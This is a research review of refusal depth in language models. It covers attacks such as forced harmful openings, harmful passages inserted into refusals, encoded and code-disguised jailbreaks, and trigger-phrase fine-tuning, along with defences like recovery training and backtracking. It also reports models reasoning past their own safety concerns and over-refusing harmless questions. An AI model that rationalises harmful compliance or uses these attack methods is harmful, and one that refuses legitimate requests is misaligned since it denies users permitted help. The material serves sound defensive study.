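A model can write in its reasoning that a request is harmful and then comply. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes this in models trained to reason on harmless tasks. The model acknowledges the harm and then finds an excuse, for example that the user may be a researcher or that the scenario is fictional. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a set of labels for harmful reasoning, has a category for reasoning in which the model says it should refuse and then argues against refusing, separate from reasoning in which it denies that the request is harmful.

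The pattern also occurs in a much larger model. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, on 100 requests that raised a conflict of values. When instructed to leave the ethical concern out, R1 complied every time. In 83 cases, its reasoning mentioned the concern and set it aside as a condition of the task, and R1 never objected first. Without that instruction, R1 put the concern ahead of the request in 57% of cases.

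These cases involved conflicts of values rather than plainly harmful requests, and nobody resampled the chains of thought. The cases still show that a concern in the text is poor evidence that the model was ever likely to refuse.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI developed a training method meant to make the reasoning matter more. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that chat models fail partly because they have to respond at once, and partly because they must infer the safety rules from examples. The method teaches a model the text of the rules and how to reason about them:

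1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives a model harmful and borderline prompts together with the relevant safety rules, and collects chains of thought that refer to the rules.
3. It removes the rules from the prompts, filters the examples, and fine-tunes the model on what remains. The model has to learn to recall the rules by itself.
4. It applies reinforcement learning, with scores from another model that can see the rules.

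OpenAI illustrates the result with a chain from o1, its first reasoning model. A user asks how to take untraceable payments for a website so that the police can't find them. The request is in ROT13, a simple cipher that replaces each letter with another, and the user tells the model not to print the decoded message. In the chain, the model decodes the text, notes that the user is asking for help avoiding the police, goes through the policy, and concludes that it must refuse. The answer is one short sentence of apology and refusal.

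In this example, the request looks like nonsense until the model decodes it, so a well-founded refusal has to come after that. The model can decode the request in its reasoning, which a chat model can't easily do in the opening of its response. OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. The two models differ in many other ways, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

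Deliberative alignment seems to move the decision to refuse into the chain of thought more than it spreads the decision out. GPT-OSS-20B, which had this training, was the model whose answers varied least once the chain was fixed, with a standard deviation of 0.003, so the outcome is almost certain by the time it starts its answer. The training did not make gpt-oss models good at recovering within the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that a short forced opening stopped most of the models' refusals.

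Moving the decision can still help, because the model has written down its reading of the request and the relevant rule before it answers. It is less certain how much the model uses them. Ri and colleagues found that the first token of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning largely predicted whether it would refuse. On their difficult test sets, it complied with 27% of the harmful prompts and refused 45% of the harmless ones, while the figures for Qwen3-8B were 87% and 6%. GPT-OSS-20B was much more cautious, but it wasn't clearly better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

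Training other models on chains that apply safety policies had a similar effect. After training on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 such chains, Qwen3-8B complied with 41% of the harmful prompts but refused 46% of the harmless ones. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model trained on STAR-1 refused a harmless request because it contained the word "weed". A model trained to assess the harm answered the request.

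Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used the method to train small chat models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) on the reasoning of larger ones. They sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt. For a significant share of the prompts on which a single answer had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. Training had also changed the model's token probabilities less on unsafe answers than on safe ones, so the unsafe answers resembled what the model would have written before training.

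So after deliberative alignment, a model can still refuse a request on one attempt and comply with it on another. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled whole answers and didn't test whether a model could recover after starting a harmful chain of thought.

### When the harm takes work to find

On other tasks, how early a model commits depends partly on how much reasoning the task requires. The commitment boundary that Scalena and colleagues found came early enough that stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) found that commitment built up over much of the reasoning when a model had to search for one of several valid solutions. Commitment rose by 11 percentage points in gpt-oss-20b, and by 44 points in a small Qwen model, around the point where the model first tried a possible solution.

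Most tests of refusal use requests that are easy to judge. A request for bomb-making instructions is plainly harmful as soon as the model has read it, so deciding early is not in itself a failure. A better test of deliberation would use requests whose harm becomes clear only after some reasoning.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) provides indirect evidence on where reasoning models decide. When a short prompt contained the harmful request word for word, the models gave a safe response every time. When they had to combine several pieces of information to work out what the user wanted, they did so only 52% to 60% of the time. In the unsafe cases, the models had presumably worked out the request and then continued without refusing.

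This is what we would expect if refusal depended mainly on how the prompt looks at the start. But models without a chain of thought showed the same gap, so the gap may have more to do with how harmful requests appear in safety training than with when the model decides. Nobody has yet resampled these chains of thought to see whether the chance of refusal rises when the harmful aim becomes clear.

Little of this has been measured on larger models. Neither Ri and colleagues nor Yamaguchi and colleagues tested a model larger than GPT-OSS-20B, which Ri and colleagues list as a limitation. The strongest models are also harder for outsiders to study. As Yang and colleagues point out, the developers of these models don't release the reasoning unaltered, so researchers can't cut a chain at a chosen sentence and have the model continue from there.

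## Can training teach a model to refuse from the middle of an answer?

Ordinary safety training doesn't teach a model to switch from a harmful answer to a refusal, so several research teams have added training that does. Their models stop far more often after a forced opening. They do worse when the harmful text is longer than in training or appears in an unfamiliar place. One model also refused most of the harmless questions that sounded dangerous.

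### Safety recovery examples

Qi and colleagues wanted to make a model unlikely to continue a harmful answer even when the first tokens were already in place. They built what they call safety recovery examples, which consist of a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and a refusal, and used them as training data. The refusal starts wherever the harmful text stops, often in the middle of a sentence.

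Training reduces −ln p(refusal | request, first k harmful tokens). The harmful tokens are only context, so the model isn't trained to write them. Half the time k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise k is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100, so the model is trained to switch to refusing at different points in the answer.

Qi and colleagues used 256 of these examples. Llama-2-7B-Chat generated the refusals, and a copy they had fine-tuned to comply generated the harmful answers. They also mixed in everyday instructions, with Llama's own earlier answers as the targets, to keep the rest of its behaviour as unchanged as possible. The full loss was 0.2 times the recovery loss plus 0.8 times the loss on everyday answers.

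The table shows how often the model then gave harmful answers to the HEx-PHI requests.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 forced tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 forced tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| String of characters added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The general quality of Llama's answers fell slightly. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, dropped from 51.8% to 49.5%. Qi and colleagues don't report how often the new model refused harmless requests.

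In the last two rows, the model writes its own opening, so the training has some benefit beyond forced openings. But half of the recovery training consisted of ordinary refusals, and Qi and colleagues didn't test a model given only those, so some of the improvement may come from the extra refusals.

### Protecting the opening instead

Recovery training gave only partial protection against people who fine-tune the model themselves. After training on 100 harmful answers, the original Llama gave harmful answers 88.9% of the time, and the recovery-trained version did so 55.2% of the time. For this threat, Qi and colleagues instead tried leaving refusal dependent on the opening and limiting how much later training could change that opening.

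In ordinary fine-tuning, every token in an example pushes the weights towards making that token more likely. Their method multiplies the push by

w = 2 / (1 + R^β)

Here R is the token's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, and β sets how strict the limit is. At the start of training, R is 1, so w is 1 and training proceeds as usual. When a token has become ten times as likely, w is 0.02 if β is 2 and 0.89 if β is 0.1. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The training signal on the first five tokens therefore weakens as soon as their probabilities start to rise, while later tokens can change almost freely.

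| What Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on | Harmful answers, ordinary method | Harmful answers, constrained method |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Answers by an "absolutely obedient" assistant | 79.5% | 8.1% |
| Refusals, but harmful answers after a secret phrase (tested with the phrase) | 90.9% | 10.9% |

It matters which tokens have the strict limit. With the weak limit at every token, harmful training still succeeded 86.2% of the time. The strict limit at every token almost always prevented this, but the model also learned harmless tasks less well. It learned to write database queries nearly as well as with ordinary fine-tuning, but its summaries improved less and its mathematics got much worse. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, it solved 2.1% of the test problems, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 37.4% when only the opening had the strict limit.

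The method also needs a learning-rate warm-up. Because w is 1 at first, a few large early steps can change the opening of the answer too much before the limit takes effect, so Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Without the warm-up, the "obedient assistant" training succeeded 69.6% of the time against the constrained method. For harmless training, the warm-up accounted for nearly all of the reduction in harmful answers. After fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, Llama gave harmful answers to 23.4% of requests with neither measure, 3.8% with the warm-up alone and 3.2% with both.

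A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could use this method, but someone who has downloaded the weights can train with the ordinary loss instead.

Repairing a model afterwards may also take little training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that a model lost its refusals after fine-tuning on 100 harmless samples, and that training on ten safety examples then reduced successful attacks to 0%. Starting the answer with "I'm sorry" also restored much of the model's safety without any training, which suggests that harmless fine-tuning mainly disrupts the opening of the answer.

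A model that leans towards refusing at the start of a response can still go on to write harmful text. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian et al., 2026) scored how strongly code-writing models leaned towards refusing at the start. Of the 68 harmful requests that scored between 0.6 and 0.9, 52 still led to harmful text. The paper's defence, SafeHold, therefore trains the model on the complete refusal as well as on the decision to begin one.

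### A refusal target at every token

A recovery example contains only one switch from harmful text to refusal. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan and colleagues added a second exercise that trains the model to give "sorry" as the next token after every token of a harmful answer, so a 300-token answer provides about 300 of these switches.

They trained Llama-3-70B on 3,000 harmful requests and 60,000 ordinary ones, and compared the two exercises on several attacks. One attack removes the formatting tokens, so the model continues a text instead of replying to a user. Another hides the request in a code-completion task. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

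| Training | Text continuation | Code completion | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 95.0% | 86.0% | 76.0% |
| One turn per example | 25.0% | 88.0% | 78.0% |
| "Sorry" at every token | 5.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| Both exercises | 4.0% | 21.5% | 24.0% |

Training with one switch from a harmful answer to a refusal per example helped a great deal when the model had to continue a text, but not at all when the request was hidden in code or reworded by PAIR. In the code attack, the harm emerges only as the model fills in the program, and the result doesn't look much like the harmful answers used in training. Direct preference optimisation on the same data didn't help against the code attack either, so including harmful answers in the training data isn't enough by itself.

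The extra exercises also changed where refusals appeared. After ordinary training, about 20% of the refusal words in safe answers came after the start. With the extra exercises, 50% to 55% did. When the training included "sorry" at every token, 22.3% of answers had a refusal word after the 30th token.

### Harmful text inside a refusal

All the forced openings so far put the harmful text first. In June 2026, Lyu and colleagues instead cut off a complete refusal at a random position, added a short harmful passage and let the model continue. More than 75% of the time, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B failed to return to refusing, and as few as ten harmful tokens could be enough to cause this.

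A long refusal doesn't prove that a model can return to refusing after it has produced harmful text. Lyu and colleagues argue that autoregressive consistency, the tendency to continue in line with the text so far, sustains the refusal and then sustains harmful text in the same way after a harmful passage.

The exact percentages depend on a crude measure. Lyu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if none of a list of refusal phrases appeared in the next 50 tokens, so a model that returned to describing the dangers without using a listed phrase would count as a failure. The test is also more useful for diagnosis than for representing everyday attacks, because the attacker must be able to write part of the model's answer.

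Yuan and colleagues tried something similar in 2024. They started each answer with a refusal followed by an offer to give the information anyway, and their model stayed safe on every request. But these openings contained no harmful instructions, so the test was easier.

### Training on the hardest position

Lyu and colleagues then trained models against the new test. They call the general approach adversarial safety alignment because the training searches for the situations where the current model is weakest.

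1. For each harmful request, software picks 32 random positions in a refusal and places the same 50-token harmful passage at each one.
2. At each position, it measures how readily the model would continue the harmful text, using the average log-probability per token of the next part of the harmful answer.
3. It also measures how readily the model would refuse, using the same average for whichever of four short refusal openings the model finds most likely.
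4. It subtracts the second number from the first, keeps the position with the highest result, and trains the model to write the refusal from there.

Suppose that at one position the model typically gives the harmful tokens a probability of 0.5 and the refusal tokens 0.05. The score is ln 0.5 − ln 0.05, or 2.3. At another position the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.3, and the score is 0.29. The software would choose the first position, where the model is less likely to refuse.

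Three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat were trained further on the same requests. One was trained with ordinary refusals, one with refusals after a harmful opening, and one with refusals after a harmful passage at the hardest position. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded with 25 and 100 harmful tokens.

| Further training | Opening, 25 tokens | Opening, 100 tokens | Inside a refusal, 25 tokens | Inside a refusal, 100 tokens |
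|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| After a harmful opening | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| After a passage at the hardest position | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

The top row gives the comparison missing from the 2024 experiment. Training on more ordinary refusals left the model with almost no protection against forced openings, so the improvement must come from training it to switch to a refusal partway through an answer.

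Training at the hardest position worked best against attacks inside refusals and about as well as the older method against attacks on openings. On Gemma-2-9B it did somewhat worse on openings, where 29.2% of attacks succeeded at 100 tokens, compared with 22.6% for the older method. The older method may look weaker here than it is, because Lyu and colleagues always used 50 harmful tokens, whereas Qi and colleagues varied the number between 0 and 100. Lyu and colleagues also didn't report a model trained at random positions, so we can't tell how much the search for the hardest position contributes.

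### A habit of reconsidering, or a trained pattern?

The results fall between two possibilities. A model that had learned to reconsider in general would recover from harmful text wherever it appeared, while one that had learned only the training pattern would recover only when the text was similar in kind, length and position to the training examples.

Some of the learning does transfer. The model trained on harmful openings had never practised on harmful text inside a refusal. Compared with training on ordinary refusals, its training still prevented 76% of successful attacks of this kind at 25 tokens and 60% at 100 tokens. It prevented 95% and 75% on forced openings, which the model had practised. Yuan and colleagues trained their model only on English, and it also resisted harmful requests in French, Spanish, German and Chinese.

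However, the decline in refusals with length suggests that the models are not judging their own answers. Harm becomes more obvious as harmful text builds up, so a model that was judging its answer should find it easier to stop. Probes on an inserted assistant header do become more accurate as an answer grows. But the models trained on 50 harmful tokens failed more often at 100 tokens than at 25, and a recovery-trained Gemma refused only about half of the requests after 500 tokens. Longer harmful text also makes further harmful text more likely, so the models may have learned to reconsider, but not strongly enough to overcome that effect.

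The code attack is the clearest failure of transfer. The model trained with one turn per example had learned to stop a harmful text that someone else had started, but it was no better than before at stopping a harmful program that it was writing itself. The second ability is closer to what a developer needs, because many users can't force the opening of a response.

Lyu and colleagues got better results on attacks of this kind. After training at the hardest position, the success rate of an attack that adds a string of characters fell from 34.5% to 2.5%. But they compared the trained model only with the original Llama, which already resisted the other three attacks more than 90% of the time.

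Later work has tried training models on a wider range of examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models in stages and then measures how much less likely they are than an unaligned model to write each token of an unsafe answer. For tokens 20 to 100, the average difference in log-probability rose from 3.3 to 9.0, so a typical token went from about 27 to about 8,000 times less likely. A low probability for one particular unsafe text doesn't show what the model would write instead. The staged models also resisted forced openings better.

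*Self-ReSET* (2026) argues that harmful openings written in advance cover only a small part of the mistakes a model makes, and that those mistakes change as the model learns. It therefore uses reinforcement learning on the model's own unsafe reasoning, which ordinary reinforcement learning rarely includes. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) starts earlier, adding regular reflection on safety to the pretraining text. It still describes deep alignment as an open challenge.

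### Refusing too much

Neither Qi and colleagues nor Lyu and colleagues report false refusals, and a model could score well on their tests just by becoming more likely to write "I cannot" at any point in any answer. To check for this, researchers could give the model the beginnings of harmless answers to sensitive questions and count how often it breaks off.

Yuan and colleagues found that their method raised the false refusal rate from 18.8% to 64.0% on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Adding 200 XSTest questions to the training data brought the rate back to 18.0%, while the average success rate of attacks rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. But they tested the model on the remaining XSTest questions, which are very similar to the ones it trained on, so it may still refuse too often on other sensitive subjects.

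An experiment by Kim and Kim suggests how such mistakes arise. They trained models on 256 harmful requests and added an explicit refusal statement only when the request contained a particular word, such as "kill" or "steal". The models then refused more of the harmless questions containing that word, while their answers to other questions hardly changed. A model trained to write "sorry" after thousands of harmful passages could likewise learn to write it in response to alarming words, unless its training also includes harmless answers that contain those words.

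### Taking back what the model has written

A model that eventually refuses may already have written harmful text. Yuan and colleagues therefore also counted any answer that contained a harmful step as a failure, even if the model then apologized. The results changed little, because their model nearly always refused before giving any harmful steps.

Another way to limit the damage is to discard the unsafe text. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to produce a special reset token when an answer had become unsafe, and then start again. The model can still read the discarded text, which may help it write a safer answer, but the software shows the user only what follows the reset.

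After supervised fine-tuning on examples of resets, Llama-3-8B reset in only 0.2% of its answers to the safety test requests. Zhang, Chi and colleagues then added preference training, with pairs that favoured a reset after unsafe text and discouraged one after safe text. The reset rate rose to 49.9%, and unsafe answers fell to 1.5%, compared with about 5% for models trained on the same data without resets.

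Since those models were unsafe only about 5% of the time, most of the resets probably followed text that was still harmless. In one example, the model writes "Sure", resets at once and asks the user to rephrase the request without violence. The reset may work partly by letting the model start its answer again, which also helps when random sampling happens to produce a bad start. When Zhang, Chi and colleagues switched from greedy decoding to random sampling, unsafe answers rose from 5.2% to 14.4% without resets, but only from 1.5% to 2.8% with them.

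Resetting cut the success rate of forced openings from 85.0% to 2.6%, though these openings were short phrases of agreement, not long harmful passages. AutoDAN, which writes elaborate jailbreak prompts, still succeeded 37% of the time. On the safety tests, users waited about a second longer for the first useful token, and the system produced about 12% less useful text per second. In tests unrelated to safety, the models almost never reset.

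*Backtracking for Safety* (2025) points out that starting over is wasteful when only one sentence in a long answer is harmful, so its method goes back to the harmful part and replaces it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) simplify this to a command specifying how many tokens the software should delete before the model continues. They found that the 2025 method's training data had damaged general quality, and the trained model won only 28.2% of comparisons against a standard one. When they instead made training data by inserting harmful passages into good answers written by the model itself, the win rate rose to 49.4%.

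They then used reinforcement learning, in which another model judges each answer. A safe answer scores 1, as does one that the model successfully corrects. A harmful passage left in place scores −1, an unnecessary deletion −0.5 and a failed correction −0.2. If corrections always succeed, deleting a passage has a higher expected score than keeping it when the chance that it is harmful exceeds about 43%.

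Attacks that placed harmful text in the middle of an answer succeeded 81% of the time against the standard version of Llama 3 8B. Reinforcement learning without deletions reduced this only to 61%. Supervised training on examples of deletion reduced it to 5%, and adding reinforcement learning brought it to 3%. On Gemma 2 9B, the rate after training on the examples was 3% with or without reinforcement learning, so nearly all the improvement on this test came from the examples. The test closely resembles those examples, which makes it a poor measure of whether the model has learned to catch its own mistakes.

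Deletion hides harmful text only if the software holds the text back long enough. Sel and colleagues delay the output by a small buffer of tokens, but if the model deletes more tokens than the buffer holds, the user will already have seen some of the deleted text. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can read the deleted text and can also make the reset token less likely. When Zhang, Chi and colleagues lowered that token's logit by 20, their model gave unsafe answers twice as often.

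## Would a refusal built the way people build one spread the decision?

Recovery training keeps the usual refusals and changes the text before them. Developers could instead train a model on refusals more like Bea's, with thanks before the "no" and a reason after it. Such a model might spread its decision to refuse over more of its answer, which could make a forced opening less effective. The idea is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly, and the closest experiments mostly measured other things.

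### The argument, step by step

1. People spread a refusal over several parts. There is often a preface, then the refusal, then an account, and sometimes an alternative such as another day.
2. Developers mostly train models on refusals that open with a formula, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that".
3. This training changes the model's predictions mainly in the opening, so a different opening can prevent the refusal.
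4. If the training refusals had several parts and no formula at the start, more of the response would affect whether the model refuses.
5. An attacker who controls only the first few words would then have less control over the outcome.

Recordings of conversation support the first step, at least for wording. The best evidence for the second is the public dataset in which Kim and Kim found that 89% of the responses began with stock phrases, though large developers may use different data. Qi and colleagues' experiments support the third step by showing where training changed the model, but they don't show that the formula was the cause.

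The last two steps are conjecture. Li and colleagues come closest to proposing them when they suggest that alignment training could target features from research on human refusals. But their aim is to make refusals treat users better. They trained no models and don't claim that such refusals would be harder to attack.

Training refusals are also more like human ones than the argument implies. The typical refusal in that public dataset declines first and then gives reasons, as Bea did. The training refusals mainly lack a preface and some variety in how they begin.

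### A preface can become a formula

A preface doesn't leave the outcome open, because when someone starts their answer to an invitation with "well", they are already likely to refuse. A model trained on many refusals that start with the same preface could learn a much stronger link between that preface and refusing.

Kim and Kim tested this by putting "Thank you for asking!" in front of safety examples that gave reasons but contained no refusal statement. After training on reasons alone, Llama-3.1-8B answered 65% of harmless questions that sound dangerous. It answered 45% when the reasons followed the thanks, and 40% when they followed a stock refusal. The polite phrase thus lowered the answer rate by 20 percentage points, compared with 25 for the stock refusal, even though it doesn't suggest a refusal.

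Presumably only the safety examples had the phrase, so the model learned to refuse after beginning an answer with thanks. Replacing the stock refusal statement with 15 different ones helped somewhat, and the model then answered 55% of the questions.

Training on the later words of a refusal may also have little effect, since well-predicted tokens produce small gradients. Putting the reasons first doesn't avoid this problem. If an answer opens by calling the request illegal, the model can already predict a refusal, so training on a closing "I can't help with that" changes little. The first words of the reason may then decide the refusal, as a stock opening phrase otherwise would.

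Refusals that give their reasons first also don't train the model to stop a harmful answer once it has begun, so they may give as little protection against forced openings as the ordinary refusals that Lyu and colleagues tested.

### Moving the refusal statement to the end

The most direct test of wording comes from the same experiments by Kim and Kim. They had a larger Llama model rewrite 256 refusals to put the refusal statement first, in the middle or last, and keep the other sentences as close as possible to the original. A fourth version had no refusal statement. They then fine-tuned four base models on each version, together with the same ordinary examples.

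The table shows the percentage of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that each model answered, over two test sets.

| Place of the refusal statement | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 40 | 52 | 48 | 47 |
| Middle | 55 | 57 | 53 | 62 |
| End | 56 | 60 | 55 | 63 |
| No statement | 65 | 76 | 68 | 71 |

Moving the statement to the end reduced false refusals in all four models, and moving it only to the middle achieved most of that reduction. These moves reduced safety only slightly. On two sets of plainly harmful requests, the models complied at most 4% of the time with the statement in any position, and at most 6% without it.

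When asked how to blow up a balloon, the Llama model trained to put the statement first apologised and warned about safety, while the one trained on reasons alone called it a fun activity and gave instructions. Both refused when asked how to blow up a house, but the model trained on reasons did so by explaining that it is illegal and dangerous, without ever writing "I can't". Karen also turned Vicky down by explaining why, without saying she couldn't.

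The reasons helped more when they named what the user had asked for. In one version, the reason for refusing to help with counterfeit money began "Counterfeiting money is illegal". In another, it referred only to "this kind of behavior". Llama answered 75% of the harmless questions after training on specific reasons and 63% after training on generic ones, and the other three models improved by 9 to 15 percentage points. A generic reason fits any request that sounds alarming, but it is hard to write a specific reason for refusing a harmless request, such as a question about a balloon. However, the models trained on specific reasons complied with harmful requests slightly more often, up to 8% on one set.

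Cutting each reasons-only answer to its first sentence, about as long as a bare refusal statement, kept most of the improvement, so length doesn't explain the benefit. The effect also appeared without training. An untuned Llama base model with two example refusals in its prompt answered 83% of the harmless questions when the examples gave only reasons, and 59% when they also contained a refusal statement.

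Kim and Kim tested what the opening depended on by blanking out one token of the question at a time and measuring how much this changed the entropy of the model's first token. Entropy is high when many first tokens are plausible and low when one dominates. They inspected 153 harmless questions by hand. The model trained on reasons alone depended mainly on meaningful parts of the question in 150 of them. The model trained with a refusal statement first did so in only 17, and usually depended on alarming words or words with little meaning.

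Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, describe a related cause of false refusals. A harmful training request such as "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?" contains harmless parts, including the request for help and the video. Training a model to refuse the request also links these harmless parts to refusal. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the harm from the training requests and keep the rest. They tested the harmless remainders on a Llama 3 model whose safety training had been removed. It refused 4% of them before fine-tuning and 71% after.

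So the opening formula affects which requests a model refuses, but that doesn't show when the model decides. These experiments achieve only the first of the three meanings of "spread out", since the refusal statement comes later in the wording. Kim and Kim used greedy decoding, so each request had a single outcome, and they didn't resample from later positions or force harmful openings.

The entropy measurements also don't show whether the decision was spread out. On harmful requests, the first token was less predictable after training on reasons alone, but a model could be certain to refuse and still have many ways to begin the refusal.

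### An assessment before the decision

*ShallowDefend* describes a defense against attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. Before each reply, the model writes one line about what the user wants and whether it could cause harm. It then writes COMPLY or REFUSE on the next line, followed by the reply.

The researchers trained this with reinforcement learning on conversations they already knew to be harmful or harmless. The model scored 1 if the label in its final turn was correct and a reply followed, and 0 otherwise. In this version of the method, no judge reads the reply.

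| | Safe replies, Llama-3.1-8B | Safe replies, Qwen3-8B | False refusals on XSTest, Llama | False refusals on XSTest, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.9% | 46.1% | 10.0% | 7.2% |
| With the instructions only | 66.3% | 71.8% | 8.0% | 14.8% |
| After training | 90.4% | 93.4% | 20.4% | 26.4% |

The safety figures are averages over five sets of conversations. Training made both models much safer against these attacks, and more likely to refuse harmless questions.

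The divergence between the trained and untrained versions is hard to interpret as evidence that a decision builds up during the assessment, even though it peaks near the marked position of the decision label. The researchers compared the two versions on the original model's direct answers, which contain no assessment and no label. They took the label position marked on the plot from where the label usually falls in answers written in the new format.

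Their interventions are more informative. In one, they replaced the assessment and label with a standard text ending in a label they chose, and let the model write only the reply. When the label was REFUSE, even the untrained models gave safe replies every time. When it was COMPLY, the untrained models became much less safe, while the trained ones mostly stayed safe. The label strongly affects the reply, but training also changed how the models reply after a given label.

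The researchers also trained Llama with each of the two lines removed in turn. Removing the label did more harm than any other change they tried. Against attacks written by people, the model with only an assessment was less safe than the original. Removing the assessment and keeping the label reduced safety far less and mainly led to more false refusals. In this experiment, a single explicit decision protected the model better than the deliberation before it, which counts against the idea that spreading a decision over more text makes it sturdier.

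There is also little sign that the outcome stays open during the assessment. When the researchers sampled 12 answers to each direct harmful request at different settings, the trained models almost never chose COMPLY. The outcome for these requests was practically settled before the assessment began. It may stay open longer in the multi-message attacks, which are harder to judge, but nobody resampled those from within the assessment.

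To test something close to recoverability, the researchers forced the REFUSE label and then the first tokens of a harmful reply. In the untrained models, a handful of these tokens removed most of the safety the label had provided. The trained Llama resisted short harmful openings well, but resisted less as the openings got longer. The trained Qwen did only slightly better than the untrained one.

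*ShallowDefend* therefore spreads out the wording of a refusal, if we count the assessment as part of the answer. It does not show that the model decides late, and it adds some recoverability in one of the two models. The assessment is also only loosely comparable to a human preface. Bea's "well" and her thanks prepared Rose for a refusal, whereas the assessment helps the model decide to refuse, and a developer could hide it from the user.

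### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, begin with a weakness of training a model either to comply or to refuse. OpenAI's earlier model o3 received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. It gave full calculations for the neutrally worded request and refused the more suspicious-sounding one, though the answer would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

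Safe completion trains the model on what the answer contains. The method builds on deliberative alignment, so the model still reasons about written safety rules. It first learns to choose between three kinds of response:

- a direct answer, when the request is harmless
- a general answer without operational details, when the rules restrict the subject
- a refusal with a brief reason and constructive alternatives, when the model can't safely help with any part of the request

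Reinforcement learning then rewards each answer with h × s, where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well or offering a useful alternative. The table uses invented scores to show the effect.

| Answer to a dangerous request | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
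| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| General advice with one detail too many | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with good alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

A reward for refusing correctly would treat the last two answers alike. Here the model gains by going beyond the formula.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusal training and one with safe completion, and tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe completion made answers safer when a request could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The two models were about equally safe on plainly harmless and plainly malicious requests.

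The new model's safe answers to malicious requests scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of this increase comes from the scale itself, since a bare refusal scores 1 by definition and a refusal with concrete alternatives can score 3. But human reviewers also found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons, and the other model's in 30%. They rated similar shares of the two models' answers safe (90% and 87%), and gave the lowest safety rating to a third fewer of the new model's answers.

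The wording of these refusals changes mostly after the "no". GPT-5's sample answer to the pyrotechnics request opens with "Sorry—I can't help" and continues with safety standards and offers of safer help. Li and colleagues also found that nearly all of GPT-5's refusals were explicit. In the pyrotechnics example, the reasoning before the answer already includes the conclusion that the model must refuse. So safe completion makes the refusal longer, but there is no evidence that it delays the decision.

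Building refusals this way could still improve recoverability. When an answer gives general information about a restricted subject, its safety may depend on one number in the tenth sentence. Young's analysis implies that reinforcement learning trains the positions where the next token still affects how harmful the answer is. If many training answers are like this, later tokens should receive more of the training signal than when the model decides once at the start.

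Nobody has reported testing this with forced openings or position by position. Unsafe answers tended to be less severe after safe-completion training. This could be because the model leaves out dangerous details as it writes, or because it decides on a vaguer answer at the start.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes another way to make refusals more constructive. The method adjusts a model's activations as the model answers, to draw out explanations and alternatives without changing which requests it refuses. If this works as intended, the contents of a refusal can change a good deal without any change in the decision to refuse.

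### The missing experiment

A direct test would train matched models on refusal-first and reasons-first answers, then measure each model's commitment point and recoverability. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Kim and Kim have done the training half, using nearly the same sentences in different orders.

In a related comparison, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026, *Beyond Shallow Alignment*) trained three base models on the same harmless and harmful requests, with or without reasoning before the safety decision. The table shows how often attacks succeeded and how often the models refused harmless XSTest questions. StrongREJECT contains harmful requests, both direct and in six simple kinds of disguise, while WildJailbreak contains more varied attacks.

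| | StrongREJECT attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no reasoning | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, no reasoning | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, reasoning | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 7.4% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 4.3% | 36.6% | 24.0% |

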